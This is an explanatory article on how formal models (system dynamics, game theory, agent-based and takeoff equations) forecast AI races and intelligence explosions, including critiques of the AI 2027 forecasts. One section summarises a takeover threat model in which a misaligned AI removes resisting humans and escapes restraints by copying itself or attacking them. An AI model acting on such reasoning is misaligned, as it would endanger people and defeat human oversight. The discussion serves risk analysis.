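# Choosing between system dynamics, agent-based, discrete-event and game-theoretic models of AI risk and takeoff

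## Four ways to model AI progress and competition

Formal models of AI progress and competition use equations or rules to work out how AI development might unfold under stated assumptions. Forecasters use them to estimate when AI systems will take over AI research and how fast progress will be afterwards. Economists use them to study whether rival developers will neglect safety. Most of these models use one of four modelling paradigms: system dynamics, discrete-event simulation, game theory and agent-based simulation. The paradigm determines how a model represents time, actors and decisions, before any data are added.

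### The questions

Many of the models forecast when something will happen. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, built its *AI Futures Model* (2025) partly to forecast when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model also forecasts takeoff, AI's progress from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In some simulations takeoff lasts months, and in others it stalls until more computing power arrives. The forecast dates change often. The group headed its update of 10 November 2026 "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

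An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving their successors. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Some version of this loop already runs, since AI companies report that their own systems speed up their research. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the open question is whether the loop could keep accelerating progress without more computing power or human staff. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers in the field remain divided on this question.

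Other models concern the AI race, in which firms or states compete to reach advanced AI first and may sacrifice some safety for speed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. The obvious obstacle, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is that a firm may see no point in holding back when its competitors could simply carry on. Whether that reasoning holds, and what a pause or a rule would change, depends on competitors' choices, so a forecast of dates alone is little help in answering these questions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that this is partly why decision-makers have underused forecasts, and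 they want forecasts that show how different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices would shift the timeline.

### One example, modelled four ways

Suppose there are two AI companies and a level of safety knowledge that rises over time. Danger begins when the more capable company's systems get ahead of that level.

System dynamics is modelling with accumulated quantities (stocks), rates of change (flows) and the feedback loops that connect them. The electrical engineer Jay Forrester developed it in the 1950s to study industrial firms. Mathematically, a system dynamics model is a system of differential equations, as *From System Dynamics and Discrete Event to Practical Agent Based Modeling* (Borshchev and Filippov, 2004) explains. Here each company's capability and safety knowledge are stocks. In an invented example, both companies' capability starts at 10 units and grows by half each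 year, while safety knowledge starts at 20 units and gains 5 a year. Capability passes safety knowledge when 10 × 1.5^t = 20 + 5t, which happens after about 3.1 years. To get a takeoff, the modeller would also let capability raise its own growth rate.

In discrete-event simulation, the state changes only when an event occurs, and the clock jumps from one event to the next. In *simmer*, Ucar, Smeets and Azcorra (2017) give customers arriving at a bank as a typical case. For the two companies, the events would be finished training runs, releases and accidents. Suppose each company releases one new model a year, with the same average growth as before, and each year's safety gain comes just before the release. At the third release, capability is 33.75, still below safety at 35. At the fourth, capability is 50.6 and safety is 40. Changing only the treatment of time makes capability overtake safety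 about ten months later than in the smooth version, and puts it more than 10 units ahead in a single step.

In a game-theoretic model, each actor chooses its best action given what it expects the others to do. Firms choose their own growth rates, so the modeller doesn't supply them as inputs. In the game that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, each of two firms sets its speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold X rises at a constant rate. Once the leader's capability A exceeds X, both firms face the risk of a common disaster. The disaster's hazard rate (the probability per unit of time that it strikes, given that it has not yet struck) never falls as the gap D = A − X widens. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, until a disaster ends both firms' profits. The analyst looks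 for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. When the hazard is high enough, the equilibrium can have two equally capable firms race up to the threshold and then keep pace with it, so that capability never exceeds the threshold.

Agent-based models simulate many separate actors who follow their own rules and interact, and the modeller observes the overall pattern that results. Two companies are too few for this, so the modeller would add more developers. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes such a race. In every round, each developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them to move faster. Whichever behaviour earns more spreads through the population, as if less successful developers were copying more successful ones. The developers don't need to work out a best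 reply. The result is the share of developers who ignore precautions, whereas the other three versions gave a date or a strategy.

### Five structural choices

The four versions differ in their structural assumptions. These are choices about a model's form, such as which equations or actors it includes, rather than the values of its parameters. The table shows how each paradigm usually makes the five choices that matter most for AI.

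| | System dynamics | Discrete-event simulation | Game theory | Agent-based simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Flows continuously | Jumps from event to event | One decision, rounds or continuous play | Fixed steps, or event to event |
| **Aggregation** | Totals and averages | Single items passing through a process | A few players | Many individuals who may all differ |
| **How actors decide** | Equations set the rates | The process has fixed rules | Each player picks a best reply | Rules of thumb, copying, learning |
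| **Randomness** | Usually none | Durations and accidents | Chance events, averaged into expected payoffs | Who meets whom, who copies whom |
| **What stays fixed** | The feedback loops | The order of the stages | Payoffs and rationality | The behaviour rules |

The treatment of time affected a real forecast as well as the invented example. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model let improved algorithms take effect during takeoff without waiting for a new AI model to be trained with them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that including this training time made very fast takeoffs less likely.

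Aggregate models leave out who interacts with whom because items in the same stock, as Borshchev and Filippov put it, have no individuality. In their example of a product that spreads by word of mouth, the flow of new customers equals the contact rate, times the chance that a contact persuades, times existing customers, times potential customers, divided by the total population. This formula is based on a well-mixed population, in which every actor is equally likely to interact with every other. Using it to model how a safety practice spreads among AI developers would mean assuming that a start-up and a leading laboratory watch each other as closely as two leading laboratories do.

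Game-theoretic and system dynamics models differ most in how they represent actors' decisions. A system dynamics modeller who thinks companies will slow down after an accident has to write that reaction in as an equation. In a game, the reaction follows from the payoffs, so it depends on what the modeller assumes the firms care about. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster matters to firms only through lost profits, and they note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find restraint easier to sustain.

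Porgo, Norris and colleagues (2019) explain in *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, a glossary for medical researchers, that a deterministic model describes average behaviour and suits large numbers of individuals, among whom chance matters less. Such a model suits an epidemic in a big city but not a contest between two or three leading AI companies, where one accident at one company could decide the outcome.

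Modellers also choose what to leave out or hold constant. Borshchev (2013), in *Multi-Method Modeling*, observes that problems often fit no single paradigm, and that a modeller who sticks to one ends up with clumsy workarounds or treats part of the problem as an outside input. Models of AI progress often do the latter. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so the game cannot show racing firms leaving safety research short of staff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) holds research shares constant. The AI Futures Project's forecasts, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes government intervention to slow it.

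The paradigms also overlap. Fudenberg and Koh's game uses differential equations, the mathematics of system dynamics. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds a racing game to a calibrated model of takeoff. Han studies a game whose strategies spread through a population. The analysis uses differential equations for very large populations, but needs simulation of individual agents for finite populations or for developers linked in a network. This single research programme is therefore hard to place in one column of the table. A paradigm's name is a hint about a model's default settings, which readers can check against what the model actually does.

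In 2004, Borshchev and Filippov described the established simulation traditions as separate communities that never talk to each other and whose methods are taught to different students. Lorenz and Jost, in *Towards an orientation framework in multi-paradigm modeling*, add that each community rarely questions the assumptions behind its method.

### Uncertain numbers and uncertain structure

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about a number in the model, such as the yearly growth factor of 1.5 in the example. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the model's form, such as whether capability grows smoothly or in jumps, and whether the companies react to each other.

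The standard treatment for uncertain numbers is Monte Carlo simulation. The modeller draws each parameter at random from a plausible range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times to get a spread of results. In the smooth version of the two-company example, drawing the growth factor from between 1.3 and 2 spreads the crossing date from about a year and a half to a little over six years. That looks suitably humble. Yet capability passes safety in every single draw, because compound growth always overtakes a straight line, and no draw contains a company that stops at the threshold. More draws would not help. In symbols, with M for the structure and θ for the parameter values, the sampling estimates

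p(date | M) = ∫ p(date | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

and M sits behind the bar on both sides. The spread of dates is conditional on the structure being right.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much this matters in practice. In December 2025, the group moved its forecast for full automation of coding about three to five years later. It attributed most of the shift to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, rather than to new evidence about AI.

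Modellers can sometimes represent uncertainty about a model's structure as a parameter. The AI Futures Model, for example, has a setting for whether the time horizon of AI systems grows superexponentially, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential curve. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, points out in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this setting, one of 33 parameters, could by itself move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Sampling over such a setting covers the structural uncertainty, but only among the alternatives that the modellers included.

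Health economists also struggle to account for structural uncertainty. *Strategies to identify individuals with monogenic diabetes* reports that its researchers dropped a planned probabilistic analysis because it could not fully capture the important structural uncertainties and would therefore mislead. *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment* states that no well-established method exists for including structural uncertainty in probabilistic analyses.

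The remaining option is to build models of different forms and compare them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) recommends using several different quantitative models of AI progress. The models need to differ in the assumptions that most affect their results. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive, using three indicators: time horizon, company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of its forecasters became somewhat more confident because the three results agreed closely. But all three indicators feed the same underlying model, so a mistake in how it represents AI speeding up research would affect all three results.

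### How much a model might have to contain

A model may also leave out the thing in dispute. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) illustrates this with a rocket. Alice has pointed it at the Moon, and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can be wrong about a great deal and still help settle Bob's objection, as long as it includes the Moon's motion.

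They apply the same test to the argument that a powerful AI with badly specified goals would wipe out humanity, which takes many dynamics to model. People cannot write down exactly what they value, because concepts like "human" and "happiness" are many levels above physics. A model in which the AI chooses between two buttons marked "help" and "harm" assumes away that difficulty. An AI could take almost anything apart for resources, including what people need to survive, so the model must let the AI do this to its world and must include extinction as a possible outcome. People would resist, which gives the AI a reason to remove them first. The AI might also get around its restraints by working through other people or organisations, building copies of itself, attacking the restraints physically, or doing something its designers never foresaw, and the model must allow at least one of these.

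Kovarik and colleagues add that the modeller must at least have tried to be accurate. Chess, for example, is a poor model of medieval war. They worry that each requirement makes the model more complicated, and that a model meeting all of them may be impossible to analyse rigorously. They take no position on whether the extinction argument is correct.

Fudenberg and Koh's game stays solvable by leaving all of this out. It represents everything that might make advanced AI dangerous as one function, the hazard rate at a given distance above the safety threshold. The game can show how two firms would respond to a given hazard, but the hazard has to be estimated or assumed separately. Readers who accept the proofs but disagree about the hazard could therefore expect opposite behaviour from the same two firms.

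## How feedback equations produce a takeoff forecast

Most quantitative models of takeoff use equations from growth economics. In system dynamics terms, they have a stock (how efficient AI software is), a flow (how fast research improves it) and a feedback loop, since better AI can do more of the research. These models are seldom called system dynamics, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents its models as graphs that separate stocks from flows.

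The label fits only in part, because many of these models take the supply of computing power, or compute, as a list of yearly values that the modeller fixes beforehand. Those models therefore have no feedback loop in which AI revenue pays for more chips.

### The Jones equation

The stock is usually algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability. If this year's algorithms need a third of the compute that last year's did, efficiency has tripled.

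The economist Charles Jones published the core equation in 1995 as a model of technological progress in general. The philosopher Toby Ord gives it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology (here, algorithmic efficiency), dA/dt is its rate of increase, L is research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β is above 0 and allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth then slows as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is the usual pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more research effort.

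AI is unusual because it is the product of research and can also supply the labour. Suppose AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the compute that runs the AI, C, times the AI's efficiency, A, because an AI that needs half the compute can run as twice as many copies. Substituting L = CA gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, the exponent 1 + λ − β determines how efficiency grows. If it is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, which means λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before and growth is singular, meaning that efficiency in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

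*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses 0.39 for λ − β and calculates that efficiency must double about 8.5 times before it grows ten times as fast. At that value, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes six months, growth is ten times faster after about 23 months and infinite after about 25. If λ − β is −0.39 instead, each doubling takes 31% longer than the last, and the ninth takes more than four years. The forecast therefore depends on which of two poorly measured exponents, λ or β, is larger.

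Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes in the infinity. Something will stop the process first, and the claim is only that the curve fits well for a while. Ord also questions whether a smooth equation suits a loop in which each trip takes time. Another limitation is that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of copies of the same researcher, not smarter ones. Ord calls this a labour explosion and suggests treating it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the two effects separately. In its model, a 1% improvement in technology yields η% more research from each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%.

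### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The equation with L = CA starts when AI already does all the research. To forecast when that might happen, a model must also say how automation spreads. Thomas Kwa of METR published a deliberately simple version in February 2026, after about 15 hours of work. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

f = logistic( v × (log CS − log E) )

S is algorithmic efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. CS is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The parameter v sets how quickly f rises as effective compute grows.

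The term L / (1 − f) represents people moving to the tasks AI cannot yet do. When AI does 90% of the tasks, the whole staff works on the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. At 99%, each remaining task gets a hundred times as many. Kwa assumes that automated tasks never delay the rest and that no task can substitute for another, so automation has the same effect as multiplying the staff by 10 or 100.

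Research output rises much less than that, because labour is only one of the inputs. If the labour exponent α is 0.25 (within Kwa's range) and compute and algorithms are held fixed, output rises by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8, at 90% automation, and by 100^0.25, or about 3.2, at 99%. For labour alone to make research ten times as fast, AI would have to do 99.99% of the tasks.

Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around.

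| Quantity | Assumed value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Fraction of tasks automated, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of finding new ideas, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
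| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; yearly growth then falls from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa's Monte Carlo simulation treats the uncertain values as independent. In the median run, AI passes 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, in most runs, algorithmic efficiency is 1,000 to 10 million times today's level and research output is 300 to 3,000 times today's.

A rough calculation by hand gives nearly the same date. At the midpoints of two ranges, with 37.5% of tasks automated at the start and 1/v at 2.85, automating 99% requires about two million times as much effective compute. If efficiency keeps growing fivefold a year and compute follows the table, that takes until around the end of 2031. Most of the forecast is therefore an extrapolation of current growth. Rising automation, staff numbers and compute keep efficiency growing at nearly its present rate while ideas get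 harder to find. Kwa finds that growth in compute, which the modeller supplies as an input, adds more to research output than growth in labour does.

Only β and v affect the date much. Even with β at 0.9, 99% automation comes in 2034, and Kwa finds that a date after 2036 requires both strongly diminishing returns and slow automation. The range of dates is hard to check against the past because AI automated little of its own research before 2025. The model also cannot produce a runaway takeoff, since f approaches 100% without reaching it and the model doesn't represent AI with better judgement than people. Kwa chose these restrictions to be conservative and uses the model only to forecast automation, not takeoff.

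### What the larger models add

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) starts with an estimate of the training compute needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), based on comparisons with the human brain. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks. The modeller then estimates how much more effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, it takes to get from AI that can do 20% of the tasks to AI that can do all of them. A wide gap makes for a slow takeoff. The model uses a Jones-type equation to calculate how automation and compute for experiments raise algorithmic efficiency. Higher efficiency increases effective compute, which automates more tasks.

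With Davidson's original settings, the model forecast AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data the same equations give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

GATE, a model from Epoch AI, uses the same method to estimate how much compute AGI needs, but also models the wider economy. In GATE, AI raises economic output, which funds more investment in compute. With its median settings, the model forecasts AGI in 2034. Cunningham and colleagues show that when AI revenue buys chips and data, the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up, so efficiency can accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to cause this alone. They expect the economic loops to work more slowly, which makes them less important for a takeoff lasting months than for one lasting decades.

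The AI Futures Model runs in three stages. The first starts from measured AI performance and extrapolates the time horizon of AI systems to the length that the modellers think an Automated Coder needs. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI speeding up its own development, and for the possibility that time horizons grow superexponentially.

The second stage adds research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. This stage lasts until AI matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all AI research without people. How long that takes depends on how much taste AI already has when coding is automated, how fast its taste improves, and how short the company is of compute for experiments.

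In the third stage, AI research runs without humans, and progress either accelerates or slows down. Further automation of coding helps less and less, because the company's chips limit how fast it can run experiments. The fastest takeoffs come from research taste alone, as better taste gets more out of each experiment and so produces AI with even better taste. This loop speeds up if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, a condition much like the comparison of λ and β.

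The model leaves out feedback loops through automated chip design, automated chip production and the wider economy. In December 2025, one of its forecasters used their own judgement to raise the model's estimated chance of takeoff within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, largely to make up for these omissions.

### Does compute limit the loop?

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use compute. If AI multiplies research labour a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, progress could stall for lack of experiments. But such a large AI workforce might need fewer experiments because it could design each one more carefully.

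Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits output however plentiful the other is. When σ is 1, the two inputs are each raised to a power and multiplied together, as in Kwa's equation.

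Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to the Jones equation, assuming that AI can replace human researchers completely and the number of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion happens whenever λ exceeds β, as before. If σ is below 1, it happens only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of past software progress by Ege Erdil and colleagues and by Eth and Davidson also point to diminishing returns. Yet Whitfill and Wu cite the same work by Erdil and colleagues as evidence that an explosion is possible if labour and compute are substitutes.

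To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives σ = 2.58 and makes labour and compute look like strong substitutes. They then changed one assumption, so that the model depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies nearly perfect complements.

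The table shows research output relative to today's when labour multiplies and compute stays fixed. The weight on labour is 0.25 throughout, as in the earlier example.

| How labour and compute combine | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, σ = 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, baseline) | 2.6 | 13.6 | No limit |
| σ = 1 (Kwa) | 1.8 | 3.2 | No limit |
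| Slight complements, σ = 0.87 (AI Futures Model) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| Perfect complements, σ = 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu's alternative) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Kwa defends a value of 1 partly by arguing that the ratio of labour to compute changes only by a factor of 10 to 100 over the forecast period, so the exact form matters little. That seems fair when comparing the two middle rows, but it would not be for the top and bottom rows. A takeoff model that runs well past full automation also moves towards the right-hand column, where even slight complementarity imposes a ceiling.

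The AI Futures Model treats labour and compute as slight complements, but it can still produce a takeoff driven by software alone because research taste raises the value of each experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's model, AI researchers only add to the quantity of labour, so a fixed number of chips eventually limits their progress. Better taste raises that limit. A sceptic about compute limits could accept a low σ and still expect an explosion, provided that AI's taste can keep improving without many more experiments.

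Data on the companies' research compute are too poor to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They concede that their alternative estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed, because the assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took only 10%. That ratio is nine to one rather than one to three, although the definitions may differ.

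METR studied Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). Outsiders will find the evidence hard to assess because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for them. Using a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%.

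That argument infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company's total spending is at least consistent with it. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If labour and compute have been rising together, we can learn little from the recent acceleration about what would happen with compute fixed, which is the case in dispute. Tadepalli's exponents do not imply an especially small speedup in that case. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour, 99% automation would make research about 12.6 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times in the earlier example.

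### What training compute does to the calibration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ by estimating the current strength of the whole loop. They use an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one capability score, and calculate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so doubling effort has produced a doubling of efficiency. Growth can therefore sustain its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which requires about 15% more research productivity per point. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is 9% per point, enough to raise effort by only about half. They add that the gain per point has been rising, so acceleration could come soon.

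The threshold is sensitive to how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. Those that Cunningham and colleagues list include threefold a year for pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for all stages of training. With tenfold progress and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is enough for acceleration. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. They point out that the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

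Analysts can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from a model's capability and training compute, but companies usually keep the compute secret. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released some of the company's internal data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and he credited rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

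Vladimir Nesov, an outside analyst, had guessed that one series of Claude models took 3 × 10^26 operations. In the discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov quickly considered lowering the estimate to about a quarter of that figure. Nesov also noted that the statement covers most of the models, so the largest ones may have used more.

Needing less compute for the same capability means that algorithms have improved. These equations use the growth rate of that efficiency, which would be unaffected if analysts misestimated compute by the same factor every year. The error matters if it has been growing. Suppose analysts estimated compute correctly for 2024 but four times too high for 2026. They would have underestimated algorithmic progress by a factor of two each year, so a measured tripling would really be a sixfold gain. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, with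 the other terms unchanged, this lowers the threshold from 15% to about 9.4%, almost exactly the gain they estimate. The fourfold error is invented, but errors of a plausible size can determine whether the estimated gain reaches the threshold.

Kaplan's account also attributes more of past progress to algorithms, which research improves, and less to compute, which many models take as given. This makes a software-driven takeoff look more feasible. But McCandlish still describes compute as an important foundation of AI research, and a small final training run may depend on many earlier experiments.

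Some of the measured algorithmic progress may also disappear if compute stops growing. Many algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning they help more in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a 2025 paper that attributes the vast majority of apparent progress in pretraining to a few such algorithms. If one were discovered during a takeoff with fixed compute, it could not be used in the larger runs where it would help more.

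In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the point but expects the effect to be small. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the older algorithms would take 10^26 operations, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale, the gain is 2.5-fold, which reduces the estimated return to research by about a quarter. Davidson thinks companies measure progress every few months, which leaves little time for compute to grow between discovery and measurement. A correction of a quarter would still determine the outcome for a loop close to the threshold. Davidson asks companies to publish the data needed to calculate the correction.

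Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on how capability is measured. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan found Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining scores but rose from 130 to 133 to 140 on Anthropic's own capabilities index because of later reinforcement learning. An estimate based on pretraining alone would show almost no improvement across the three models.

### What the equations take for granted

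These models usually follow one company, or an average of several. Whitfill and Wu fit a single research equation to four companies, allowing only for fixed differences in productivity. But compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to You. Three years at those rates would raise Anthropic's spending relative to OpenAI's by a factor of 2.4. A model that uses an average growth rate could give a reasonable date for automation but miss a change in which company leads, which researchers studying an AI race often need to know about.

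The equations also treat change as smooth. Each small gain in efficiency immediately speeds up research, and the exponents usually stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues explain why the feedback loop might weaken partway through. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes with equal compute costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's cost to zero, overall efficiency just doubles. They call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a time, then stalls until AI can improve the other process.

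Finally, these equations leave out how a company might react to a rival, an accident or a warning. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it, but Kwa's two equations have no term for a deliberate slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed one form of slowdown, in which laboratories would adopt common capability limits and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A modeller who added that rule would have to decide whether every company obeys it.

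## How structural changes moved the AI 2027 forecasts

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly since April 2025 and published its reasons each time, so outsiders can check how much of a revision came from new evidence about AI and how much from new equations. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. He and Eli Lifland, another of its forecasters, each give their own dates.

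*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. They added a note in November 2025 to clarify this.

### The original curve

The scenario's timelines model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI as productive as a company with 30 copies of each programmer, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, starting from 15 minutes in 2025, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years, and a second forecaster guessed 1.5 months.

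Each forecaster put about 40% probability on a constant doubling time and about 40% on a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a time T, the first n doublings take

T (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10T (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10T. With T at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

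The table shows how long each curve takes to reach the threshold, assuming 2,000 working hours per year. It leaves out the model's extra speedup from AI doing research.

| Starting time horizon and threshold | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
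| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 45.8 | 206 months | 44.6 months |

The forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of 80. That difference shifts the date by 28 months with a constant doubling time, but by less than 8 months on the superexponential curve. The last row starts from an absurd value, and the superexponential curve still reaches the threshold in under four years. When a Reddit user ran the group's own code with this starting value, the simulated forecast still peaked in mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

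On this curve, the date depends mostly on T and the 10%. The simulation drew T at random for each run but kept the 10% fixed, so the published spread of dates did not reflect uncertainty about that percentage.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. titotal accepted that a curve that eventually reaches infinity can be a fair approximation for a while, but found little reason to choose this one. The forecasters had argued that moving from one-month to two-month tasks is easier for people than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which have fewer examples of long tasks to learn from. The forecasters had also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this counts against the curve, because shorter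 delays make progress measured by release dates look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

The model also included a speedup of AI research by AI in every curve, so even the "exponential" option grew faster than exponentially. titotal ran the speedup equation backwards and found that it implied current progress was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI assistance sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

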